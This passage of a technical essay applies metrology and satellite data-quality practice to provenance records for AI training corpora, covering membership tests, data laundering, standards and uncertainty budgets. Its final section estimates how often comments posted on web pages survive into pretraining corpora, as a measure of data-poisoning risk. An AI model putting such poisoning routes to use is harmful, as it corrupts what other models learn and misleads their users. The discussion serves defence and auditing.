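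The verifier also has to see the data, the code and the parameters, which companies guard closely. Before this proposal, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) had suggested that a public trust could license data to developers and demand checkpoints as evidence that they had used nothing else. It also warned that commercial concerns could make developers reluctant to provide the checkpoints. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove this obstacle, because it shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. But Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, consider the amount of computation prohibitive, and the developer would still have to cooperate.

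Another option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program it ran. Sun and Li include one in their traceability framework. The verifier has to trust the chip's maker, but that may be easier than trusting every developer.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, is another gap. Its training data do not exist until the run is under way, so nobody can compute the seed from them in advance. Since 2023 this kind of training has become a much larger part of building leading models, so the original method now covers a smaller share of their training.

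### Reconstructing a missing record from the model

Most developers publish no transcript, so people who suspect that a model was trained on their texts have to infer this from its behaviour, usually with a membership test. The test checks whether the model predicts the words of a text better than it should if the text had not been in its training data.

The difficulty is that some texts are easy to predict anyway. A model may do well on a legal disclaimer simply because it has seen thousands like it. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, correct for this by subtracting part of the model's own uncertainty from its loss:

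score = loss − λ × entropy

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next words, and λ, fixed at 0.5, sets the size of the correction. A low score suggests that the model was trained on the text. A high probability for the actual word is stronger evidence of this when many next words were plausible than when the sentence was predictable. The auditor needs access to the model's word probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

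Researchers often report the accuracy of such tests as AUROC, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 50%. On a benchmark that takes both kinds of text from the same sources, Ke and colleagues reached an average of 60.0%, the highest of the methods they compared. When they set the threshold to wrongly flag 5% of outside texts, they caught 16.4% of training texts. AUROC was up to 86.5% for computer code, much higher than for other text, and only about 55% for general web text.

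A test with these rates would be of little use for searching a large archive. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data. At the average rates, the test would correctly flag about 16 articles and wrongly flag 495.

Repetition makes training text much easier to detect. In a controlled experiment, Ke and colleagues continued training a model on 56 short passages and held back 55 similar ones. The two groups' scores were almost the same before this training, but no longer overlapped after the model had gone through the 56 passages between eight and nine times. A web page that appears once among trillions of training tokens leaves a much fainter trace, whereas fine-tuning often repeats a small data set several times.

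Membership tests can work extremely well on fine-tuned models, as long as the developer used the original wording. In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, and a simple loss test separated those articles perfectly from others, with an AUROC of 100%. When they instead trained on versions that another model had rewritten in a lyrical style, the same test, applied to the original articles, had an AUROC of 53.9%. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 4% of the articles, which is no better than chance.

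They call this practice data laundering and try to counter it by guessing the style of the rewriting. An auxiliary model rewrites the owner's texts in 23 styles, such as lyrics or instructions, and the auditor looks for the style that the suspect model continues most confidently. The auditor then refines the rewriting instructions and runs the ordinary membership test on the rewritten texts. Averaged over several kinds of laundering, this raised the AUROC of five existing tests from 62–69% to 68–77%. The tests then caught 16–30% of the training texts at a 5% false positive rate. In a control experiment where the model had never trained on the owner's texts in any form, the method found no false evidence, even though it searches for the instructions that give the strongest signal.

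Huang and colleagues test whether a model's output as a whole resembles a particular data set, rather than looking at individual texts. They start with blank or neutral prompts, so that the auditor's wording does not steer the answers, and use variations on those answers as further prompts. They compare 2,000 outputs with 2,000 samples from the owner's data, in both meaning and word choice. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and they report evidence of use only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 0.5.

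The auditor needs only the model's answers to use this method. In tests on medical and legal data, it correctly identified 95.62% of the models that had used the owner's data and wrongly flagged 4.38% of the others. It worked even when the developer had paraphrased the data or passed the knowledge on through a second model.

These error rates are probably optimistic. Huang and colleagues chose their thresholds using the same three pairs of data sets on which they report results, and the closest innocent case had a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.53, which straddles the threshold. A hospital whose doctors write much like those at the hospital next door might be wrongly accused of using that hospital's data. The audit also counts as successful if it recognises a model from a portion of the owner's data that the model was not trained on, so a positive result shows that the model learned from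 that source but does not identify the records. That may be enough in a copyright dispute, but it is much less useful against poisoning, where a few hundred bad documents could matter a great deal without noticeably changing the output's overall style.

### How metrologists deal with records they cannot see

Calibration laboratories also keep their detailed records private, so metrologists rely on accreditation rather than trying to reconstruct those records from the certificate. Assessors read the records in confidence, watch staff at work, and review the laboratory's performance in comparison exercises. In these exercises, an organiser sends the same object to several laboratories, which measure it without knowing each other's results, and then checks whether the results agree within their stated uncertainties.

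National institutes have no laboratory above them, so they assess one another. Under the 1999 mutual recognition arrangement, they measure the same travelling standards and publish how far their results differ. Experts from other institutes also review what each institute claims it can measure. BIPM lists the accepted claims in a public database.

AI developers could borrow much of this. An accredited assessor could confidentially inspect a company's attestations, rerun some of the processing, and insert altered documents into a test copy of the pipeline to see whether the checks catch them. The company would publish only its roots and the assessor's verdict. Choi and colleagues already assume a verifier whom the developer trusts with its secrets, but don't specify who that would be.

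Assessing training data this way presents two serious difficulties. First, a comparison exercise for thermometers works because the laboratories are measuring the same temperature. An assessor can devise an equivalent test of whether files have changed, but has no agreed object for testing whether a company's filters remove false or malicious text. Second, assessors of laboratories look mainly for incompetence and carelessness, while an assessor of training data would also have to consider that an attacker, or the company itself, might behave well during the visit and differently a week later. The log would help because it covers the time between visits.

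Accredited bodies can already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI that includes a control on recording where data came from. But the certificate covers the company's management system and does not establish that any particular corpus is intact.

### Standards and rules in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have repeatedly slipped malicious code into widely used programs, so software companies have worked on attestations longer than AI companies have. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement that identifies each file by its hash, so it can describe a data set as easily as a program. SLSA, a related framework, grades how well a software producer protects the process that turns source code into a finished program. Its higher levels require the service that builds the program to sign the record itself, so that the programmer cannot easily forge it. An AI developer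 could apply the same rule to text extraction and filtering. No comparable grading for training data appears to be in wide use.

Signing finished models is further along. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Users can then confirm that they have the model its publisher signed, but a model trained on poisoned data can still have a valid signature.

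Government advice now deals more directly with data. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, which companies are not required to follow. The agencies recommend hashes, digital signatures and an append-only record of where data came from, and they discuss both weaknesses that Carlini and colleagues found.

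In October 2026 the National Information Standards Organization, an American body that sets standards for libraries and publishers, announced a narrower project (NISO, 2026). This 12-month pilot will develop a minimum set of metadata that would stay with scholarly content when AI systems retrieve it to answer a question. Publishers and librarians want this partly because they judge the value of content by how often people use it, and readers who get answers from an AI system may never visit the publisher's site. The pilot is about retrieval, so it would not document what a model learned in training.

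The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. For text collected by crawling, large providers must describe their crawlers, say when they collected the text, and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. The tourist office might find its domain on the list, but a small site may well fall below the cut-off. The template does not require hashes or a list of documents, so nobody could use the summary to check whether the page about the bay was in the corpus or which version was used for training.

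The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, go further. Providers will have to document the origin of their data and, where appropriate, take measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

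## How satellite data carry their quality record through processing

Satellite operators alter their data at least as heavily as AI developers alter web text. A satellite sends signals to the ground, not temperatures, and several organisations may process those signals before they yield a figure such as 18.4 °C. Space agencies and metrologists have developed a method that would let users of the final figure learn how far to trust it. The method is good, but the agencies have adopted only parts of it.

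### The five processing levels

Space agencies sort satellite products into numbered processing levels, from raw signals at level 0 to complete maps at level 4. *Applying principles of metrology to historical Earth observations from satellites* (Mittaz, Merchant and Woolliams, 2019) describes the levels for instruments that passively record light or heat from the Earth.

Level 0 is the raw transmission. It contains a whole number, called a count, for each detector reading, along with timings and engineering data such as the instrument's temperature. Radio links have limited capacity, so the satellite sends each count as only 10 to 16 bits. Ten bits allow 1,024 values, so one step is about 0.1% of the instrument's range, and any finer detail in a reading is lost to later stages.

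At level 1, the operator converts the counts into radiance, the amount of radiation arriving from one patch of the Earth, and adds the place and time. The readings now have a physical unit, but they also share errors because the operator applies the same calibration to many pixels.

Level 2 contains the quantities scientists want, such as sea surface temperature, at the spots where the instrument was looking. Specialists call calculating these quantities from the instrument's measurements retrieval. It often has more than one possible answer, because a warm sea under moist air can look the same from orbit as a cooler sea under dry air. Analysts often use a weather model to help choose one, and part of the resulting temperature then comes from outside the satellite's data.

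For level 3, producers average the level 2 values in each cell of a regular grid over a set period, for example one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude over a month. Averaging reduces noise and makes the files much smaller, but it removes local detail. It also introduces a sampling problem, because if clouds hid the sea for most of the month, the average covers only the clear days.

Level 4 products have no gaps. Producers fill the empty cells by interpolation, sometimes combining data from several satellites with measurements from ships and buoys. Climate modellers need such maps because their models require a temperature for every point of the ocean, but some of the values are for places and days that no instrument observed.

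Each processing level inherits the uncertainty of the level below it and usually adds more. The level numbers are only a rough guide, because some products mix features of two levels and agencies define the subdivisions differently.

### A quality indicator for every product

In 2010, CEOS, the committee through which space agencies coordinate their Earth observation work, endorsed the Quality Assurance Framework for Earth Observation (QA4EO). Its central principle is that all data and derived products should carry an indicator of quality tied to a reference, preferably the SI, so that users can judge whether the data suit their purpose. In *Fiducial Reference Measurements (FRMs)*, Goryl, Fox and colleagues (2023) explain that the framework's founders adapted it from the practices of international metrology.

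The principle applies to every processing level, not just the finished map. Mittaz and colleagues interpret it to mean that each radiance at level 1 and each temperature at level 2 needs uncertainty information that fits its own circumstances. A single uncertainty figure for a whole mission is not enough, because an instrument ages and its temperature changes as it passes in and out of sunlight.

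Users of level 2 products more often get a quality flag, which rates each pixel from good to bad. These flags are hard to interpret because their meaning varies by product. A flag may reflect the size of the uncertainty or the producer's confidence that the pixel shows open water. Mittaz and colleagues also object to flagging a reading as bad merely because its uncertainty is large. If the producer states the uncertainty, the user can decide whether the reading is useful.

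### The FIDUCEO method

FIDUCEO, a European research project involving NPL and the University of Reading, turned the principle into a procedure. The project dealt with old satellites, whose designers built them for weather forecasting and did not expect the data to be used to measure climate change. *Principles behind the FCDR effects table* (Woolliams, Mittaz and colleagues, 2017) sets out the procedure for level 1 records.

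Analysts begin by writing down the measurement function, the equation that turns the raw inputs into the result. For many instruments it looks like this:

L = a₀ + a₁C + a₂C² + 0

Here L is the radiance, C is the count from the detector, and a₀, a₁ and a₂ are calibration parameters. The most important is a₁, the gain, which sets how much radiance each count represents. The a₂ term corrects for a detector that does not respond in exact proportion to the radiation.

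The "+0" at the end of the equation represents whatever the other terms leave out. For instance, the detector's true response may not follow a quadratic curve. Analysts expect such effects to average zero, so the term adds nothing to the radiance. They still have to estimate how far from zero the effects might be in any one reading, and include that in the uncertainty.

Next they draw an uncertainty tree, a diagram with the measurement function in the middle and a branch for each of its terms. They follow each branch outwards to its physical causes, such as electronic noise or stray light. They label the branches with sensitivity coefficients, which measure how much the result changes when one input changes slightly. A cause that seems negligible still goes on the tree, and anyone who later leaves it out of the calculation has to justify this in writing.

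For each cause, the analysts then fill in an effects table. The example below condenses one that Mittaz and colleagues published for the Advanced Very High Resolution Radiometer (AVHRR), a scanner that American weather satellites have carried since 1978. The instrument calibrates itself against a warm internal target, and the table covers errors in the estimated temperature of that target.

| Entry | Error in the temperature of the AVHRR's calibration target |
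|---|---|
| Term affected | The target's radiance |
| Channels affected | All three infrared channels |
| Pattern along one scan line | The same error affects every pixel |
| Pattern from one scan line to the next | Neighbouring lines share much of the error, and distant lines share none |
| Pattern from one orbit to the next | Unknown |
| Shape of the distribution | Bell-shaped |
| Size | Estimated from the behaviour of one infrared channel |
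| Sensitivity coefficient | A formula derived from the measurement function |

The entry "unknown" is useful because anyone who wants to average the data over several orbits can see that the necessary information is missing, and can look for it or allow for the gap.

The level 1 radiances, with their uncertainties and error patterns, then become inputs to the level 2 retrieval, which needs its own measurement function, "+0" term and effects tables. Producers must pass on the error patterns with the data because errors that many pixels share do not average out at level 3. Limited storage means they have to summarise these patterns. Storing one uncertainty for each reading would less than double the size of a product, but fully describing how the errors in a million readings relate to one another would take about a trillion numbers.

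The work often improves the data as well. Metrologists correct every error they know how to correct before they state an uncertainty, and while searching for causes they find errors that nobody had noticed.

### One sea surface temperature, from count to map

Suppose an AVHRR passes over the sea outside the bay. On each sweep across the water, its scanner also takes ten readings of cold space and ten of the internal target. If the target's radiance is 100 units and its count differs from the space count by 500, each count represents 0.2 units. A patch of sea whose count differs from the space count by 450 then has a radiance of 90 units, before the small correction for non-linearity.

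The target's radiance is therefore crucial, and the operators calculate it from the target's temperature and emissivity (how efficiently it radiates). Mittaz and colleagues describe the quoted emissivity, 0.985140, as purely theoretical and much less certain than six digits would imply. The temperature is a bigger problem because it can vary by more than 1 °C across the target, in a pattern that changes as the satellite orbits. The operators simply averaged the readings from four thermometers attached to the target's base.

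Earlier researchers had suggested using the spread of the four readings as a rough uncertainty. Mittaz and colleagues reject this because it leaves the main error in place. They correct that error using the 3.7-micrometre infrared channel, whose gain should stay constant throughout an orbit. If the gain appears to change, the estimated temperature of the target must be wrong, and the size of the change indicates by how much. They adjust the temperature accordingly and use the remaining variation to estimate its uncertainty.

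For one pixel from the satellite NOAA-12, where the problem was severe, they list the error variances due to the target's temperature. The square roots give standard uncertainties of about 0.33 °C in the 3.7-micrometre channel and 0.27 °C in the 11- and 12-micrometre channels. One cause can therefore contribute more uncertainty to a pixel than the 0.2 °C attached to the reading of 18.4 °C in the earlier examples.

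The "+0" term needed separate work. The detectors for the two longer wavelengths are distinctly non-linear, and their physics does not guarantee a quadratic curve. Mittaz and colleagues did not have the manufacturer's data, so they adapted a computer model of similar detectors on another series of weather satellites. They found that assuming a quadratic curve introduced an error of only thousandths of a degree. That is negligible compared with the other effects, but they argue that they could not have claimed traceability without testing this.

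To follow the errors into level 2, the researchers simulated the whole process, so they knew the true sea temperature. One set of ocean and weather data stood in for the real world. A different set represented what analysts would know about it, which is always imperfect. The retrieval started from this estimate and adjusted it to fit the simulated satellite readings. They repeated the retrieval for 1,000 versions of the instrument's noise.

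The errors fell into separate clusters rather than a bell-shaped curve because the level 0 counts had coarse steps, and this effect was still visible after two stages of processing. Mistakes in the starting estimate also biased the results, so the errors were not centred on zero. The instrument and the retrieval both contributed substantially to the final uncertainty, the retrieval more so. Mittaz and colleagues give no single uncertainty for sea surface temperature, and no single figure would suit every pixel.

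Their worked example stops there. They explain what a producer should do for level 3, but warn that a full calculation for a monthly average over a cell about 110 kilometres wide could be too large to carry out. They do not cover level 4.

### Independent measurements on the ground and at sea

A laboratory can calibrate a satellite instrument against SI standards before launch, but the launch shakes it, and its parts and the onboard calibration target then degrade in space. Since nobody can bring the instrument back to the laboratory, a strict metrologist would hesitate to call its readings traceable to the SI.

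Operators compare satellite readings with measurements made on land, on ships or from aircraft. For sea surface temperature, the best of these come from infrared radiometers on ships, which observe the same thin surface layer as the satellite. In 1998 several teams took their radiometers to Miami and checked them against a standard source that NIST supplied. Further comparisons in 2001 and 2009 became a model for other kinds of measurement.

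Since 2013, specialists have used the term fiducial reference measurement for an independent, fully characterised and traceable measurement that people make in order to check satellite data. Goryl and colleagues list eight required characteristics:

- Traceability: documents tie the measurement to a reference that the community accepts, ideally the SI.
- Independence: the measurement owes nothing to the retrieval process of the satellite under test.
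- Uncertainty budget: the provider keeps a complete budget for the instruments and for the processed results.
- Documented protocols: the provider publishes its procedures and follows them.
- Accessibility: other researchers can get the data and check the processing.
- Representativeness: the provider documents how well the measurement matches what the satellite observes, and assesses the uncertainty of the comparison.
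- Adequacy of uncertainty: the total uncertainty is small enough for the type of satellite sensor.
- Utility: the data serve a whole class of satellites and not just one mission.

EUMETSAT's *Fiducial Reference Measurements (FRM)* reproduces an older list that has only the first five. The three additions concern how well the reference matches what it is used to test. An excellent thermometer on the beach would satisfy the older list but be of little use for checking satellite readings of the open sea.

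A calibration certificate alone does not satisfy the traceability requirement, because the provider must also show that it used the instrument properly. However, the reference can be one that specialists have agreed to use, even if it has no certificate. For example, they may check radar images against the Amazon rainforest. An agreed reference like this is easier to imagine for text than a link to the SI.

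CEOS sorts these measurements into four classes. Class A meets all the criteria for its type of sensor. Class B meets many of the key ones and should reach class A soon. Class C is clearly useful for checking satellites and has at least a clear path to a higher class. Class D is for new providers who meet the criteria at a basic level and have a plan to improve. Providers assess themselves, someone else verifies the assessment, and a CEOS working group reviews it.

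*CEOS FRM assessment framework* (Castracane, 2026) shows that the system is still being tested, with a second pilot of 16 types of measurement in progress in June 2026. Two networks that measure how much sunlight the ground reflects, RadCalNet and LANDHYPERNET, had received class C. RadCalNet is one of the field's best-established references, so the low grade suggests that the assessors are not being lenient. Independence is harder to achieve, since the assessor and the verifier for LANDHYPERNET both had NPL addresses.

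### Grading a satellite product

Space agencies increasingly buy data from commercial satellite companies and need to judge its quality. *Joint Earth Observation Mission Quality Assessment Framework* (Hunt, Albinet and colleagues, 2026) provides guidelines for doing this with optical sensors. The guidelines grew out of a European Space Agency (ESA) project and a collaboration with NASA. An assessor summarises the results in a coloured grid called the quality matrix.

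Three columns cover the company's documents. Under "product information", the assessor grades the basic description, access to the data, the file format and the user guides. "Metrology" covers calibration of the radiation readings and of their positions; traceability; uncertainty; and any outside data the company used. "Product generation" covers the processing algorithms. A separate column summarises tests of the data themselves, and its top grades require analysis by someone other than the satellite's owner.

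The grades are Basic, Good, Excellent and Ideal. The criteria for two of the metrology cells are roughly as follows, where GUM stands for the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, the standard manual for metrologists.

| Grade | Documents on traceability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A diagram that lacks some important steps | A limited comparison with other sensors |
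| Good | Most of the important steps and sources of uncertainty | Some use of the GUM, or a broader comparison with other sensors |
| Excellent | A rigorous uncertainty tree and chain, with all reasonable steps | The full GUM method, with an uncertainty for each pixel |
| Ideal | The same, with a link to the SI | The same, with an account of how errors are related |

A cell can also be marked "not assessed" if it was outside the study's scope, or "not assessable" if the company supplied too little information. A padlock in the corner of a cell means the evidence is confidential. Hunt and colleagues say the main conclusions from confidential documents should generally still be public.

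The matrix has no pass mark. A Basic grade may be good enough for some purposes, and assessors have to judge for themselves what is fit for purpose. Companies are also free to ignore the guidelines.

### How far practice has caught up

In 2019 Mittaz and colleagues knew of no current satellite processing chain with a complete and traceable uncertainty analysis from level 0 or 1 to the higher levels. Most level 1 products did not include uncertainties, nine years after CEOS had endorsed the principle that they should. Engineers usually drew up an uncertainty budget while building a sensor, but agencies rarely passed this information on to users, and commercial secrecy could make it hard to obtain.

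Uncertainty reporting has improved since 2019. Hunt and colleagues report that producers increasingly supply rigorous uncertainty information for individual pixels at levels 1 and 2. ESA's Sentinel-2 mission, for example, has a tool that calculates it on request. But they also report that producers still typically use methods that do not comply with the GUM. A company may give as its uncertainty either the performance figure from the sensor's original specification or a single difference from another sensor. Detailed uncertainty trees remain an aspiration for future missions. It is unclear whether any producer now has the complete chain that was missing in 2019.

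In *The Importance of Data Quality in Enabling Interoperability*, CEOS still has to recommend basic practices, asking producers to state the measurand and its uncertainty in all products and to follow QA4EO.

Progress on putting measurement references in orbit has been mixed. TRUTHS, a satellite that ESA was building on Britain's behalf, was designed to measure sunlight and its reflection from the Earth with a direct link to the SI, so that other satellites could be calibrated against it. But Britain withdrew its funding at the end of 2025. The UK government (2025) has moved the money to other Earth observation work. ESA's *A benchmark for climate data* (2021, since updated) describes the mission as suspended, while *Satellite*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's database, lists it as cancelled.

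NASA's CLARREO Pathfinder has a similar purpose. The instrument launched on 15 May 2026 and is now on the International Space Station, according to NASA's *CLARREO Pathfinder*. In July NASA reported its first measurements, five minutes of data from a strip of western Canada and the nearby ocean in more than 600 wavelength bands. The target is an SI-traceable standard uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.6%, which would be five to ten times better than existing sensors. The instrument had just begun several months of tests, so the July report shows that it works but not that it has reached the target.

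Even if it does, sea temperature measurements will not benefit directly. NASA gives the instrument's range as 350 to 2,275 nanometres, which covers reflected sunlight, but the AVHRR measures sea temperature at 3,700 nanometres and above.

### Levels for a training corpus

An AI developer could divide a corpus into levels in the same way and attach a quality record to each. The raw crawl corresponds closely to level 0, since both are the data as they arrived, before anyone interpreted them. Text extraction is a little like the conversion to radiance. It has no calibration target, but the developer could check for drift by regularly running the extraction program on what metrologists would call a check standard, a fixed set of pages for which people have prepared the correct text.

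Filtering training data is like removing cloudy pixels before a sea temperature retrieval. A filter that records only "keep" or "remove" has the same weakness as a quality flag, so the developer should also store each document's score. If someone later discovers that the filter overrates a certain kind of page, the stored scores will help find other pages it overrated.

The comparison with satellite data is weaker for the training mixture. Level 3 processing averages many readings into one, which reduces the effect of a single bad reading, but mixing leaves each document intact, so a poisoned document remains as harmful as before.

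Synthetic rewriting uses a language model to turn existing text into new training text, for example by recasting web pages as textbook lessons. Like a level 4 map, the new text fills gaps with material that nobody observed or wrote. A false statement about the bay could survive the rewriting in completely different words, so a search for copies of the original page would miss it. Developers usually rewrite text before they mix it, so the order of the last two levels is not fixed.

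At each level the developer should also state the assumptions the process makes, as satellite analysts do with the "+0" term. Those analysts expect the neglected effects to average out to zero, but a developer cannot expect that when an attacker is deliberately exploiting one of the assumptions.

The records need not take up much space. If a page has 4,000 characters, a 200-byte record adds about 5%. Most of the effort would go into checking samples by hand to estimate the error rates.

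| Level | Satellite data | Training corpus | What the corpus's quality record would hold | Assumption to state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raw counts and engineering data | Raw crawl | Address, time, server response, crawler version and hash for each page; a list of failed or incomplete downloads | The server sent the crawler the same page that it sends to human visitors |
| 1 | Radiances with place and time | Extracted text | Link to the stored page; program and settings; estimated shares of prose lost and unwanted text kept, with uncertainties | The pages checked by hand resemble the rest |
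| 2 | Sea temperatures and other retrieved quantities | Filtered text | Scores and thresholds for each document; estimated rates of wrong removals and wrong acceptances; number and origin of the duplicates removed | The scores reflect the qualities that the developer wants |
| 3 | Averages on a regular grid | Mixture | Share of each source and how often the model sees it; proportion of the text with complete records from the lower levels | The chosen proportions suit the model's purpose |
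| 4 | Complete maps with the gaps filled in | Synthetic rewriting | Link to each original; the rewriting model, its version and its instructions; a label marking the text as synthetic; estimated rate of changed or invented facts | The rewriting model was not itself trained on poisoned data |

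## Uncertainty budgets, and what one for a training corpus would contain

A developer who keeps a quality record at every processing level ends up with many separate error rates, such as those for text extraction and filtering. Judging the finished corpus requires combining them. Metrologists do this with an uncertainty budget, which lists every known source of error in a result, along with its size, its effect on the result and its correlation with the other sources. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the current text of the GUM, gives the rules. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008) is the same text under another title, and ISO and IEC have confirmed it as a current standard.

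### The law of propagation of uncertainty

The calculation starts from the measurement function, y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), where y is the result and the x's are the inputs. If the errors in the inputs are independent, the law of propagation of uncertainty is

u(y)² = c₁²u(x₁)² + c₂²u(x₂)² + … + cₙ²u(xₙ)²

Here u(y) is the standard uncertainty of the result, u(x₁) is the standard uncertainty of the first input, and c₁ is that input's sensitivity coefficient, the partial derivative of f with respect to x₁. When nobody can write f down, a laboratory can estimate c₁ by changing x₁ slightly, holding the other inputs constant, and measuring how much the result changes.

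In the satellite example from the previous section, the sea's radiance was 100 × 450 / 500 = 90 units. The uncertainties below are illustrative, and the space count is treated as exact.

| Input | Value | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's radiance | 100 units | 0.5 units | 0.9 | 0.45 units |
| Sea count minus space count | 450 | 1 count | 0.2 units per count | 0.20 units |
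| Target count minus space count | 500 | 1 count | −0.18 units per count | 0.18 units |

The combined standard uncertainty is √(0.45² + 0.20² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.52 units. Halving the uncertainty of the target's radiance would reduce this to 0.35, but halving that of the sea count would reduce it only to 0.49. Engineers with a limited budget should therefore work on the target.

When a result comes only from multiplying and dividing, a shortcut is to add the squares of the relative uncertainties and take the square root. In the example, the relative uncertainties are 0.5%, 0.22% and 0.2%, which combine to 0.58% of 90 units, or 0.52 units again.

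If two inputs have related errors, the analyst adds another term for that pair:

2 c₁ c₂ u(x₁) u(x₂) r

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when the errors are unrelated. In the example, a large error in the space count would affect both count differences, so r would no longer be zero.

### Statistics and other knowledge

Metrologists evaluate the uncertainty of an input in one of two ways. The first, called a Type A evaluation, uses statistics. JCGM gives the example of 20 temperature readings with an average of 100.14 °C and a standard deviation of 1.49 °C. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 20 gives the standard uncertainty of the average, 0.33 °C.

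A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar instruments. For example, a handbook might give the expansion coefficient of copper and add only that the error should not exceed 0.40 millionths per degree. An analyst with no reason to prefer any particular value treats all values within those limits as equally likely. The standard uncertainty is then the limit divided by √3, or 0.23 millionths per degree.

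Both methods produce a standard deviation, so their results enter the formula in the same way. JCGM points out that judgement can be as reliable as statistics from a few readings, since a standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by 24%. In a budget for a training corpus, many of the important entries would have to be Type B, because nobody can produce the web repeatedly and compare the results.

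Metrologists multiply a standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, k, to get an expanded uncertainty. The resulting interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time with k = 2, and about 99% with k = 3, if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped and the estimates are based on enough data. The radiance would be reported as 90.0 ± 1.0 units with k = 2. JCGM asks that the factor always be stated.

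### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it leaves

Mittaz and colleagues sort the errors in satellite images by how many pixels share them. An independent error, such as detector noise, affects only one pixel. A structured error affects a patterned group of pixels, such as several scan lines calibrated with the same view of the target. A common error affects the whole image, and perhaps much of the mission.

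Suppose, for illustration, that each pixel in an image of the sea has an independent error with a standard uncertainty of 0.30 K and a common error with a standard uncertainty of 0.10 K. (A kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius.) The uncertainty of one pixel is

√(0.30² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.32 K

Now take the average of 10,000 pixels. The independent errors largely cancel, and their contribution falls by a factor of √10,000, to 0.003 K. The common error is the same in every pixel, so averaging does nothing to it:

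√(0.003² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.10 K

An analyst who wrongly treated the whole 0.32 K as independent would report about 0.003 K, roughly 30 times too small. Structured errors lie in between. If the pixels formed 100 scan lines and each line had its own error of 0.20 K, averaging would reduce that contribution only tenfold, to 0.02 K.

The same mistake can happen in a laboratory. JCGM describes ten resistors of 1,000 ohms, all calibrated against one standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, they have a total uncertainty of 1 ohm. The formula for independent errors gives 0.32 ohms, which is wrong because any error in the standard affects all ten resistors in the same direction.

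Text has errors of all three kinds. When staff check pages by hand, a slip of attention usually affects one page. If the extraction program cannot handle a website's layout, it makes the same mistake on every page of that site. A quality filter that scores confident prose too highly does so throughout the corpus, and measuring its error rate on a million pages instead of a thousand makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the filter's bias.

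### When simulation replaces the formula

The law of propagation treats the measurement function as a straight line near the estimated values. This works well when the uncertainties are small but can fail badly when they are large. If an analyst estimates a probability at 2% with a standard uncertainty of 2 percentage points, a coverage factor of 2 gives an interval from −2% to 6%, although no probability can be negative.

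JCGM (2008), a supplement to the GUM, sets out the Monte Carlo method for such cases. The analyst gives each input a full probability distribution, using a joint distribution for inputs with related errors. A computer then draws one value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this perhaps a million times. The average of the results is the estimate, their standard deviation is the standard uncertainty, and the range containing the middle 95% of them is the coverage interval. The method suits functions that curve strongly, results with a lopsided distribution, and budgets in which the largest input has a distribution far from bell-shaped.

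JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), an introduction to the series, treats simulation as the best way to check whether the simpler formula is good enough. Simulation takes much more computing, though, so satellite analysts often use it for one difficult quantity and put the result into the formula. Simulation also cannot account for a source of error that the analyst left out.

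### From a web comment to a training corpus

A corpus has no single uncertainty, because it is not a measurement result. An uncertainty budget needs a numerical measurand, and one useful candidate is the inclusion probability, the chance that content placed on the web ends up in a final training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this probability for comments. Someone who cannot change the tourist office's page about the bay may still be able to post a false claim in the comments below it.

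Their method, HALFLIFE, divides the journey into three stages and multiplies the probabilities:

P(included) = P(open) × P(extracted) × P(kept)

P(open) is the share of pages on which an outsider can place text. P(extracted) is the chance that text on such a page survives extraction, and P(kept) is the chance that the extracted page passes the filters. Because the second and third are conditional on the earlier stages, the probabilities can be multiplied even if the stages are not independent.

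For the first stage, Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with test text averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real websites. The extraction program kept this text in 71.9% of cases.

They then applied the filters from Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus. General rules on matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the English-language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, which leaves 5.5%. Deduplication made no difference. The whole calculation is

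0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison assumes an attacker who comments on every open page, so it shows the size of the vulnerability rather than a likely attack. They also compare a share of crawled pages with a share of a finished corpus. The filters remove other pages too, so the comments' share of the finished corpus would be higher than 0.13%.

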